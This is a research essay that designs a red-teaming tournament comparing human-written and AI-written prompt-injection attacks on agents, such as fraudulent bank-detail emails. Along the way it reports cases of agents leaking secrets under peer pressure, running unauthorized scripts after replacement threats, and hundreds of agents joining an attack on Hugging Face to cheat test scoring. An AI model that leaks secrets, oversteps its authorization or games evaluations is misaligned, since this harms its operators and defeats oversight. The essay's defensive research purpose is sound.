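An experiment by the company AE Studio in November 2026 comes closer to persuasion. *Исследование показало, как ИИ-агенты раскрывают секреты под давлением других ботов* (2026), a Russian-language news report by 24 Канал, describes it as an internal hackathon for nine coding agents. AE Studio told the agents to keep an access token, which works like a password, secret. When the agents had an ordinary question board for help, they posted the token in 2% of 43 runs. When the board had AI participants who asked for information in return, they posted it in 15% of 181 runs.

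Those percentages correspond to one run and about 27 runs. If the runs were independent, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But a single leak in 43 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 12%, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

The runs weren't independent, because leak rates ranged from zero to 68% across models. If nine agents had shared the 181 runs equally, an agent with a 68% leak rate would have produced about 14 of the 27 leaks. The gap between the boards could then depend largely on how often that model appeared with each board.

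Even a precise estimate wouldn't show that agents trust AI more than people. The participants on the AI board attached conditions to their help, so an agent stuck on its task had a reason to give something away regardless of who asked. To separate the effect of the conditions from any extra trust in AI, AE Studio would have needed a board of people who set the same conditions, or AI participants who helped unconditionally.

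Changing an agent's incentives can have a big effect even when the requester stays the same. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AE Studio's coding agents ran untrusted scripts twice as often after being told they would be replaced if they failed. That threat has no obvious connection to whether a person or an AI wrote the scripts.

A board that replies may also lead to longer conversations, and each exchange is another chance for the agent to leak the token. If an agent leaked it in 2% of exchanges, eight independent exchanges would produce a leak in $1 - 0.98^8 \approx 15\%$ of runs, which happens to match AE Studio's figure. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, similarly found that privacy violations in a simulated social network of thousands of agents were more common in conversations of several turns than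 in single exchanges.

The most useful result for the hypothesis may be that some models leaked the token more often than others. If the rates had been equal, a favoritism score would have had nothing to predict. But differences in general compliance could explain the variation just as well as differences in favoritism.

### Agents that followed one another

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking problems, some of which were unintentionally impossible, and had meant to keep them apart. But about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an AI evaluation organization. They mostly hoped to learn how to fool the test's scoring.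 Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% quickly joined in. They recognized that the attack was unethical, but thought it would help the shared effort to cheat and were generally inclined to help their "peers". This could be favoritism toward AI, but shared interest or conformity would also explain it, because most of the peers had similar goals and the attack already had many participants. Anderson adds that agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. All the peers were AI systems and no person made the same appeal, so we can't tell from the record which explanation is right.

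Agents don't always follow their AI peers. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and the cheating suddenly spread through the group. Other agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools to stop it. All of these agents had AI peers, so having AI peers can't by itself explain why some copied the cheating and others opposed it.

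### The effect of rank

An agent's role can affect its compliance even when every speaker is an AI. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tested six models in conversations between 14 pairs of roles of different rank, such as a school principal and a teacher, or a chief financial officer and an accountant.

In one experiment, one speaker tried to change the other's mind, starting from arguments in an existing set of persuasive conversations. In another, the speaker made a request that a model should refuse. The researchers compared the results when the senior character asked with the results when the junior one did.

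The senior character succeeded more often than the junior one with all six models, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points in persuasion and 2.0 to 3.7 points in obtaining harmful responses. GPT-4.1, for example, complied with 6.1% of harmful requests from junior characters and 9.8% from senior ones. Since an AI always played both characters, favoritism toward AI can't explain the difference.

These figures are not very precise. GPT-5 judged the outcomes, and human raters agreed with its verdicts about 80% of the time. When the paper compares models by size, it reports a gap in harmful compliance of 1.1 points instead of 2.1 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 1.8 instead of 3.4 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The requests were for text, some of it as mild as a dirty joke, so the results don't show how rank would affect an agent that can move money.

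Role may have had a much larger effect in the malware experiment. Lupinacci and colleagues gave the second agent the sole job of executing what its caller sent, whereas Vijjini and colleagues only described one character as senior to the other.

Training may make role and identity even harder to separate. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes one important cause of the agents' deference in the Hugging Face incident was training them to work as subagents for an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks. If the orchestrator in training is always an AI, a model could learn to obey orchestrators or to obey AI systems, and it would behave the same way in training either way. A researcher could find out which lesson it learned by testing it with a human orchestrator and with an AI that has no authority over it.

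### The effect of channel

Where a claim appears in the model's input can also matter. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the color code assigned to an item. The model could name one of three codes or decline to answer for lack of evidence. In most trials, Bronder planted a wrong code somewhere in the conversation and counted how often Claude gave that code.

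| Experiment | Where the wrong code appeared | Trials in which Claude adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| First | An earlier statement attributed to Claude | 0 of 22 |
| First | A tool result | 14 of 24 |
| First | A tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |
| Second | An earlier statement attributed to Claude | 0 of 24 |
| Second | A tool result | 7 of 24 |
| Third | Plain text announced in advance | 60 of 60 |
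| Third | A tool result announced in advance | 57 of 60 |

Bronder's third experiment tested whether Claude defers to tool results, as the first two seemed to show, by giving plain text a better chance of influencing Claude. In the prompt, Bronder told Claude in advance to inspect two records, then presented one as a tool result and the other as ordinary text in the same message. Claude now adopted the wrong code from plain text every time.

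So a claim doesn't need to arrive as a tool result to be believed. The announcement and the position in the final message both changed between the second experiment and the third, so either may have mattered. The third experiment also doesn't show that plain text and tool results have equal authority, because plain text was already at 100% and the tool result couldn't have done better.

The same tool-result condition produced 14 wrong answers in the first experiment and 7 in the second, which Bronder ran four days later. Chance could account for much of that drop, but researchers comparing AI and human senders should still test both at the same time, because testing them in different weeks could produce a gap unrelated to authorship.

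In 46 scorable trials, Claude never adopted the wrong code from statements it had supposedly made earlier. A model that gave special credence to its own words might have done so at least occasionally. However, this is only one model on one artificial task, and Claude may have noticed that the statements had no support.

Being able to check a claim may matter more than the channel it comes through. In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude a tool for looking up the code in a reliable source. Claude used it in all 144 conversations and never adopted a wrong code. Bronder also changed some of the instructions, so the tool may not fully explain the result. Still, a test that gives the mailbox agent no way to verify a supplier's account number could show an effect of authorship that would disappear in a company where the agent can check.

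### What a fair test must hold fixed

A comparison between a stated AI sender and a stated human sender has to keep five other things the same. For the bank-details email, that would mean the following:

| Held fixed | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|
| Wording | Sends the same message, changing only the words that identify the sender as an AI or a person. No intermediate agent rewrites it. |
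| Role | Gives the "AI billing assistant" and "Maria in billing" the same rank and the same authority to request a change. Neither one assigns the mailbox agent its work unless both do. |
| Channel | Delivers both messages through the same email tool and at the same point in the conversation. The agent's instructions mention both senders in advance or neither. |
| Incentive | Attaches the same offer of help, deadline or threat to both requests, and gives the agent the same reason to finish its task. |
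| Number of voices | Uses the same number of senders and the same number of messages from each. If other participants support the request, equally many do so in both conditions. |

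## Can an attack's author be varied while its content stays fixed?

An experimenter can vary the stated author of the bank-details email by changing "AI billing assistant" to "Maria in billing" and leaving every other word alone. Changing the actual author can affect the agent only if the wording changes too, because identical emails from a person and a language model would give the agent the same input.

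"Fixed content" can therefore only mean that the request, facts, reasons and pressure stay the same while the wording changes. A gap in compromise rates might then come from AI style, the subject of the hypothesis, or from something else AI writers do differently, such as writing more or picking better arguments. No single method separates these explanations cleanly, but in a tournament between human and AI attackers, researchers can try several imperfect methods on the same messages.

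### Running the tournament

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In this tournament, people and AI systems write attacks with the same goals, and the researchers replay those attacks against the same defender agents.

The researchers build a sandbox, a closed copy of the workplace where nothing the agent does has real consequences. For the accounts mailbox, it would hold invented suppliers, invoices and bank records, and reset after every run. They write perhaps 40 attack goals, such as changing a supplier's account number or getting a payroll file sent to an outsider. A program checks the records to determine whether each attack succeeded.

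*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test bed like this, built from copies of six websites, including Gmail and Amazon. The attack text sits in a field that outsiders can edit, such as the location of a calendar event, and the agent comes across it while doing an ordinary task. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks a planted button or link. Scoring clicks requires no judge and avoids most of the confusion that arises when an agent starts a harmful task but fails to finish it.

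A weak agent can still look like a safe one. Llama 4 Maverick gave in to 17% of the attacks and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20%, but Llama completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, compared with Claude's 83%. Llama may therefore have escaped some attacks because it got little done. To help check for this, the tournament should also run every task without an attack. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, used such clean runs to see what their agents recommended when nobody had manipulated the search results. In the mailbox, clean runs would also reveal whether an agent sometimes changes bank records by accident.

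For each of the 40 goals, people write ten messages and AI systems write ten, so the tournament has 800 messages. All the attackers need the same written brief, because people and AI systems usually get different instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They found that instructions for AI attackers typically open by assigning a role and often say that no ethical constraints apply, while instructions for people typically open with an objective and frequently list what is forbidden.

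Feffer and colleagues then kept the attacking model the same and varied only its instructions, using 45 versions to produce 22,500 attacks on five target models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. Those two results rest on differences among five original templates, so they may not hold elsewhere. Still, instructions clearly can change the success rate, so if a tournament gave people and AI systems different instructions, researchers could mistake the effect of the instructions for an effect of authorship.

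Comparisons between attacks also need to account for effort, such as the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. A rate for the best of many attempts isn't comparable to a rate for single attempts because the two estimate different quantities.

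*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows why it is hard to compare human attackers with AI ones. It compares an automated search, which had 800 queries per scenario, with human contestants who worked independently, often hundreds of them on the same scenario. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, ahead of the search's 69%, but the search beat the other two, so the winner depended on which person was chosen for the comparison. A tournament needs many writers of each kind, the same number of drafts from each, and a clear description of how skilled the people were.

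Human-written and AI-written attacks should also be compared within each goal, because an uneven mix of goals could create a difference in their success rates. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated attackers did better on most challenges, particularly those that rewarded systematic exploration, while people sometimes did better on challenges that called for creativity. Some AI models will also refuse to write attacks for certain goals. Researchers should leave those goals out for both sides, or the AI-written attacks will come disproportionately from the milder goals.

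### Crossing the actual author with the stated author

Each defender receives each message in three separate conversations, once signed by an AI, once signed by a person, and once with no author stated. With 800 messages, that makes 2,400 runs per defender. The AI and human signatures each appear on messages written by AIs and on messages written by people, so these runs form a two-by-two design of actual author and stated author.

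| | Signed by an AI | Signed by a person | No author stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote it | $p_{AA}$ | $p_{AH}$ | $p_{A0}$ |
| A person wrote it | $p_{HA}$ | $p_{HH}$ | $p_{H0}$ |

Each $p$ is a compromise rate. Its first letter gives the actual author and its second the stated one. Three quantities summarize the two-by-two part:

$$\text{effect of actual author} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{AA}-p_{HA})+(p_{AH}-p_{HH})\right]$$

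$$\text{effect of stated author} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{AA}-p_{AH})+(p_{HA}-p_{HH})\right]$$

$$\text{interaction} = (p_{AA}-p_{AH})-(p_{HA}-p_{HH})$$

The interaction is the label's effect on AI-written attacks minus its effect on human-written ones. The rates below, in percent, are invented examples of what different kinds of defender would produce.

| How the defender reacts | $p_{AA}$ | $p_{AH}$ | $p_{HA}$ | $p_{HH}$ | Actual | Stated | Interaction |
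|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI style | 16 | 16 | 10 | 10 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusts a stated AI identity | 16 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 0 | +6 | 0 |
| Distrusts a stated AI identity | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Trusts AI style but distrusts a stated AI identity | 10 | 16 | 4 | 10 | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| Trusts AI senders and recognizes AI prose under any signature | 16 | 16 | 16 | 10 | +3 | +3 | −6 |
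| Distrusts prose that doesn't fit its signature | 10 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | +12 |
| Ignores authorship | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experiment with only truthful signatures would compare $p_{AA}$ with $p_{HH}$. The difference between them is the sum of the two main effects, which is zero for the defender that trusts AI style but distrusts AI identity.

The interaction between an email's signature and its actual author matters because the most capable models can now tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. If a defender trusts AI senders and recognizes them by their prose, an AI signature increases its trust only in human-written emails. A defender might instead become suspicious when an email signed "Maria" reads as if a language model wrote it. That reaction would leave both main effects at zero and show up only in the interaction.

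If an attack's authorship doesn't affect how often a defender is compromised, the result is consistent with both the general-compliance account and the account that favoritism and compromise aren't linked. In all four conditions, attacks might succeed 60% of the time against a very compliant model and 1% of the time against a very cautious one. Only comparing several models can distinguish the two accounts.

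The no-label arm measures the difference in success rate between AI-written and human-written attacks when nobody has mentioned authorship, as is usual in a thief's email. It also helps to interpret a label effect. If attacks succeed 16% of the time with an AI signature and 10% with a human one, the unlabeled rate indicates whether the AI signature raised the success rate or the human one lowered it. But Soffer and colleagues warn that models may assume an unlabeled sender is human, so the unlabeled rate can't be assumed to be a neutral baseline.

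### A precedent with people as the judges

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, February 2026) reported two experiments that varied the actual and stated author independently in this way, with people in the defender's place. The texts were 100 short pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. People had written half and GPT-4 the other half, under the same instructions to sound human. The researchers chose the 50 from each source that earlier readers had found most human-sounding.

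In the first experiment, each participant rated five texts on a five-point scale. The study told participants that humans had written the advice, that an AI had, or nothing about who had. These were the average ratings for overall quality:

| | Labeled human | No label | Labeled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 wrote it | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |
| A person wrote it | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |

GPT-4's advice scored 0.44 points higher overall than people's. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.22 points for GPT-4's advice and 0.12 points for people's, but neither the label effect nor its interaction with the actual author was significant. Unlabeled advice scored almost the same as advice labeled human. This is consistent with readers assuming a human author, but the label effects are too small for it to be strong evidence.

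Many participants hadn't taken in the label. When asked at the end what the study had told them, 288 of 931 gave the wrong answer. So Festor and colleagues ran a second experiment that dropped the no-label condition, repeated the label on every page and added a small picture of a person or a robot. Only 103 of 616 failed the check, and the label now had an effect, with advice labeled human scoring 3.91 and advice labeled AI 3.60. GPT-4's advantage was still larger than the label's effect, at 0.59 points, and there was again no significant interaction. Without the second experiment, the researchers might have concluded that participants didn't care about the label, when part of the reason was that many hadn't noticed it.

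The study excluded everyone who misremembered the label, which a tournament should avoid doing. The exclusions left 268 people in the AI condition, 218 in the human condition and 155 in the no-label condition. If about 310 people started in each, the no-label condition lost half and the AI condition about one in seven. The people who remained may have differed in attentiveness between conditions, which would undo some of the benefit of random assignment. With agents, the main analysis should include every run, and how often the defender noticed the label should be reported separately.

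Giving GPT-4 and the human writers the same instructions did not keep the content fixed, because each still decided what advice to give. In this study, the 0.44-point advantage could come from wiser advice as easily as from the style of the prose.

### Swapping the label

Swapping labels is the only method that keeps the rest of the attack's wording the same. If the role, channel and rest of the setting also stay the same, any difference in the compromise rate must come from the label. However, a label swap can't test for style preference.

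The wording of the two labels matters. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, models followed wrong answers more often when their peers were labeled "AI assistant", but labeling the peers as models from a different family cut the rate to 6.9%, about half the rate without labels. An email signed by a named rival's model could therefore have the opposite effect to one signed by a generic assistant. The two labels should also be equally specific and prestigious, which is why Haverals and Martin repeated their test with plainer ones.

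If the defender has to choose between two messages, a difference in their prose can obscure the label's effect. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) avoided this by having ChatGPT paraphrase both items in each pair, so its result holds only for AI-written text. The tournament puts each label on both human and AI-written prose, so it can test whether the label has the same effect on both.

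A written label may also be a weak signal of authorship. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models can judge the same action as safer when the context implies that it is their own, but that stating this outright changes little.

The researchers must also check whether the defender noticed the label and believed it. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 64 agents in two arbitrary groups divided points between recipients. The agents favored their own group when everyone was an AI. They stopped once they learned that the other group was entirely human, but the bias could return if they became unsure of this. So a "human" signature that the defender doubts may have a different effect from one it accepts.

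Wang and colleagues measured this belief by asking a fixed question after each session and scoring, from 0 to 1, how strongly the agent thought it was dealing with a real person. The tournament could ask the same kind of question in a copy of the conversation after the agent has acted, so that the question can't influence its behavior. If "Maria" gets a belief score of 0.9 on human-written emails and 0.5 on AI-written ones, the swap had a weaker effect on belief for the AI-written emails, and an interaction may reflect only that difference.

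Anyone who adds people as judges will face a similar problem, because people often don't believe they are dealing with a human even when they are. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), only 64% of those who chatted with a human adviser believed the adviser was human. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 53% of those with a human persuader thought it was an AI.

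### Rewriting from one list of arguments

To study style, the researchers have to change an attack's wording and keep its argument. Someone who takes no other part in the study reduces each attack to a list of its requests, facts, reasons and any deadline or threat. A person and an AI then each write a new message from that list, without seeing the original. People wrote half of the original attacks, and AIs wrote the other half.

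Reducing each attack to a list of its arguments, then having both an AI and a human write it up again, separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of the wording. Suppose attacks with AI-chosen arguments succeed 16% of the time in AI wording and 15% in human wording, while attacks with human-chosen arguments succeed 11% and 10% of the time. The AI attackers' advantage would then be six percentage points, five from the arguments and one from the wording. Researchers who simply compared AI attacks with human attacks would see only the six-point total and would probably attribute it to trust in AI. Rewritten messages should be compared only with each other, since reducing a message to a list and rewriting it may weaken it, whoever does the writing.

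Human rewriters shouldn't see the AI wording at all, even though editing AI drafts into their own style would be easier. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people revised AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. The edits moved the drafts toward each person's own style, but the results remained much closer to AI text than to what the same people wrote unaided. The participants mostly didn't notice, and felt that the edited versions represented them as well as their own writing did, so rewriters' own opinions of how human the result sounds can't be used as a check.

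AI rewriting, by contrast, changes too much. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked three models to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The essays date from 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so people certainly wrote them. The models shifted the essays' meaning more than the students' own revisions did, and all in much the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that America wasn't ready for the cars because the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. A model asked to correct the grammar kept that conclusion but reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits.

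The models also used roughly twice as much emotional language, both positive and negative. In an attack, that would change the tactic as well as the style. The errors can also lean in one direction. According to *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), when an AI rewrite reverses the stance of a person's text, the reversal tends to go in the direction of the model's own bias. A model that tends to avoid assisting fraud might similarly soften every threat it rewrites, which would make AI wording look less effective than it is.

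People who don't know who wrote each rewrite should therefore check it. They extract the request, facts, reasons and deadline from the message, and the researchers compare these with the original list. If "before Friday's payment run" has become "at your earliest convenience", the rewrite fails. When one version fails, the researchers should also drop its partner, because otherwise the remaining human and AI messages would come from different lists.

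The researchers also need to confirm that the two versions still differ in style, since a null result is uninformative if they don't. Baumler and colleagues did this with a commercial AI detector and a style embedding, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts by the same writer tend to get similar numbers.

Chen and colleagues took a partial step toward this method. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the false web pages for their tests of search agents, and human reviewers went through 264 files to remove signs of the generator. The pattern of results held in a retest with content that Claude had rewritten, so the attacks weren't just exploiting one model's quirks. But both writers were AI systems, so the retest doesn't show whether human wording would have been less effective.

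### Matching attacks on length, tactic and strength

The third approach leaves the original messages unchanged, so no rewriter can damage their meaning, and compares only those that resemble each other. For each AI-written attack, the researchers look for a human-written one with the same goal and main tactic, about the same length, and a similar strength rating from judges who aren't told who wrote the messages.

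Length is the easiest feature to match and the one that most needs matching. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the AI's messages were roughly four times longer than those of human persuaders. Korgul and colleagues kept their attack texts close to 787 characters, with a standard deviation of 98, and a tournament could set a similar limit in the brief. Selecting messages of similar length afterwards is worse because it keeps unusually short AI messages and unusually long human ones, neither of which a real thief would send.

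It is also unclear how closely AI-written and human-written attacks should be matched. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that AI messages were longer and more complex than people's and expressed more conviction. Length accounted for part of the AI's advantage when the researchers considered it alone, but not once they took other features of the language into account. If AI style consists of confident, elaborate prose, then matching on confidence and complexity removes what the tournament is meant to test. A sensible compromise is to match on the tactic and the facts, cap the length, and let tone vary.

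Strength ratings raise a harder problem. Ratings contain noise, and matching on noisy ratings leaves a gap in true strength. Suppose AI attacks average 6 on a ten-point scale and human attacks average 4, and half of the variation in ratings within each group is noise. Take one message of each kind rated 5. The AI message has probably had an unlucky rating and the human one a lucky rating, so their expected true strengths are

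$$6 + 0.5\,(5-6) = 5.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 4 + 0.5\,(5-4) = 4.5.$$

The pair looks perfectly matched, but the AI message is a full point stronger. Averaging over more judges shrinks this error.

More judges won't help if their ratings don't reflect what persuades an agent. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) reports that people and models agree on the strongest cues to a persuasive argument but differ on finer ones. Novel content and assertive language sway people more, while models favor closeness to the topic and surface formatting. Two emails that people consider equally strong may therefore not be equally strong for an agent. Using models as judges would be worse. If they prefer AI style, they will rate AI-written attacks as stronger, and matching on their ratings will cancel out the preference that the tournament is meant to detect. Human judges are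 the better choice, but their ratings can't prove that two attacks are equally strong for an agent.

### Are AI attackers simply better persuaders?

Even if attacks actually written by AI systems compromise agents much more often than human-written ones, favoritism may not be the cause. AI systems might write better attacks, which would fool any reader more often. Studies of people make this explanation plausible but don't establish it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, AI systems were more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade. In a small experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an AI operator posing as a human won more trust and significantly higher compliance (46%) than human operators did. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools earlier experiments, found no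 consistent difference between AI and human persuaders.

The best reply is to measure how well the same attacks work on people. Volunteers play the accounts clerk in the sandbox, with invented money, and receive the same emails as the agents. If AI-written attacks succeed more often than human-written ones by nine percentage points against agents and by six against volunteers, only three points are specific to AI defenders. This extends the human baseline from the product-choice experiments to harmful actions.

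Chen, Chen and Li's result suggests a weakness in the human baseline, which is that some of those three points could reflect formatting or relevance that agents reward and clerks ignore, whoever supplied it. The rewriting test helps because it shows whether the advantage stays with the arguments or with the wording. If it stays with the wording and appears only against agents, that is about the strongest evidence for the style account that a study of frozen messages can provide.

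*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* also gives a reason to count actions and ignore ratings. Participants judged AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their final donations, with real money at stake, didn't differ between those who had AI advice, human advice or none. If agents are similar, they could rate an AI-written email higher than a human-written one and still treat the bank details in both the same way.

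### Frozen attacks and adaptive attackers

Real attackers keep trying after their first message fails. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model to choose its next persuasion tactic based on each reply. Different target models were vulnerable to different tactics, and Korgul and colleagues found the same in web agents.

Attackers who adapt are more dangerous, but they make it impossible to compare authors while holding content fixed. Each message responds to the defender's last reply, so the two attackers' content differs from the second message on. Suppose the AI attacker discovers that a defender yields to claims of authority, while the human attacker keeps trying to be friendly. A 20-point gap in their success rates would then reflect that discovery and would not show whether the defender trusts AI prose.

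To compare authors, researchers therefore have to collect finished messages from the attackers in advance and replay them unchanged. The attackers should get no feedback from the defenders in the test. If they practice at all, they should all practice on the same model, because how often an attack works on other models can depend on which model it was practiced on. Korgul and colleagues found that attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. The researchers should also replay every message, including the ones that fail. If each side submitted only messages that had already worked, much of the difference between them would disappear before the test began.

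Fixed attacks badly understate the real risk. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a fixed attack never worked on an undefended GPT-5 Mini, but an automated search that kept revising its attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A fixed attack can also fail so often that the experiment couldn't detect any effect of authorship. Fixing the content also rules out real conversation, since a scripted second message may make no sense after an unexpected reply. This matters for a study of persuasion because the meta-analysis found interactive formats more persuasive than single messages when other factors were equal.

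The tournament can include adaptive attackers as a separate arm. Their success rates would measure how much danger each defender is in but wouldn't explain why. Researchers can still test the effect of the signature in this arm by assigning it at random and hiding it from the attacker, who then can't tailor the attack to it. Any difference in compromise between "AI billing assistant" and "Maria in billing" is then an effect of the signature, including its effect on the rest of the conversation. The effect of actual authorship can't be isolated this way, because researchers can't randomly assign an attacker's prose without replacing the attacker.

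### Suspicion, recognized tests and secret use of AI

A label may itself arouse suspicion, because few business emails state that a human wrote them. The tournament is partly meant to measure distrust of AI senders, and distrust of an odd sentence would add error to that measurement. The ordinary signature of a billing assistant or a clerk is less conspicuous than a banner about authorship. The researchers can also add an irrelevant line of the same length, such as the name of a branch office, to some messages to measure the effect of any added line. But a less conspicuous label may go unnoticed, and Festor and colleagues found an effect only after they made their labels hard to miss.

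Models may also recognize that they are in a test and behave better than usual. If this lowers every compromise rate equally, it hides risk but doesn't bias the comparison between human and AI authors. The problem is more serious if recognition depends on the author. Many test scenarios are themselves AI-written, so AI-written attacks may look more like a test than a person's clumsy email does. The defender would then resist AI-written attacks more, and the researchers would mistake its familiarity with benchmarks for distrust of AI. Mixing the attacks into a long run of ordinary mail makes the sandbox less obvious. After each run, the researchers can also ask a copy of the agent how likely it thought it was that it was being tested, and compare the answers for human and AI messages. The answers are useful but not decisive, because a model may not report its suspicion.

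Finally, the people recruited to write attacks may secretly use AI to write them. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis which found that AI had written or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, and attackers paid by the message have at least as much reason to save effort. If AI writes a fifth of the "human" attacks, a true gap of ten points between human and AI attacks will be measured as eight.

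Removing every text that an AI detector flags would also remove the work of people who naturally write in a polished way, which would exaggerate the difference in style between human and AI text. Supervised writing sessions on computers without internet access are slower but more reliable. Scam emails from before the release of ChatGPT are also certainly human, but they can't mention this company's invoices, and the defender may have seen them in training.

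## How should compromises be counted and compared?

The tournament produces thousands of recorded runs, and the authorship gap researchers find in them depends partly on how they count compromises. A biased judge can create a gap where none exists, and a real gap can go undetected if the defense stops nearly every attack.

### Trials, successes and baselines

A trial is one attack message with one signature, sent to one defender agent. For the bank-details email, the program that checks the records should count the attack as successful if the agent wrote the thief's account number into the supplier's record at any point. Checking only the final record would miss a change that the agent reversed after the payment went out.

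*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write prompt injections and tests it partly on the AgentDojo benchmark. An agent counts as compromised there only if it chooses the right tool and fills in valid details, such as the recipient's address or the exact amount of a transfer.

Sometimes the outcome the attacker wants would have happened anyway. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by running the same tasks without an attack. In one task, a model reviews a code change that the attacker wants approved. GPT-4o approved 27% of the changes without an attack and 27% when the attacker simply added an instruction to approve, so that attack had no measurable effect despite its 27% "success rate". A message that pretended to come from a senior engineer raised the approval rate to 89%, which is 62 points above the baseline. In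 another task, the attacker wants a link included in an email summary, and GPT-4o never included it without an attack. Goals like this are better for a tournament because almost every success must be due to the attack.

If the baseline is the same for AI and human signatures, it cancels out when researchers subtract one compromise rate from the other. But a signature could affect the agent even when the email contains no request, so the baseline runs should include harmless emails with each signature.

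### When an AI judge decides

Some attackers' goals are hard for a program to check. For example, an agent might leak confidential information by paraphrasing it. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge such cases, but that model makes mistakes.

Yin and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against two people who labeled 200 responses without seeing its verdicts. The two people agreed with each other on every response and with the judge on 196. The judge counted the other four as successes, while the people considered them partial or ambiguous. Yin and colleagues conclude that the judge's false-positive rate is at most 2%, but four is 2% of all 200 responses, and a false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes. If only 50 of the 200 attacks had failed, the rate would be 8%.

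Judges can also undercount. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), people checked 270 responses and found that the judge had missed 26 violations and wrongly flagged 10 harmless responses. The paper reports error rates of 9.6% and 3.7%, which are shares of all 270 responses. Its other figures imply that the judge missed about 13% of the real violations and flagged about 13% of the harmless responses.

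*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. People reviewed 6,642 responses that one AI judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with the judge about only 1,437. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other AI judges did little better than chance. This is compatible with the 98% agreement that Yin and colleagues found, because their sample wasn't limited to responses that a judge had already flagged. But an attacker who keeps trying until the judge reports a success will collect many of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts, it will report at least one success in about 40% of runs of 50 failures.

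For the authorship gap, the worst errors are those that differ between labels. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is its false-positive rate. Suppose 20% of attacks really succeed under either label and the judge catches them all. If it wrongly flags 10% of failures signed by an AI and 5% of those signed by a person, the measured rates are 28% and 24%, and the four-point gap is entirely the judge's doing.

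The judge's error rates could easily differ between labels, since the judge is itself a language model and may react to AI authors in its own way. Researchers should therefore remove the signature from what the judge reads and check its accuracy separately for each label. Error rates that are the same for every label are less harmful because they only shrink the gap. For example, a judge that catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 10% of failed ones under both labels would measure a 4.5-point gap as 3.6 points.

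### Comparing the same attack under two labels

In an invented example, researchers send each of 400 attacks to a defender agent twice, once labeled as AI-written and once as human-written, with the text unchanged.

| | Succeeds as human-written | Fails as human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds as AI-written | 60 | 36 |
| Fails as AI-written | 18 | 286 |

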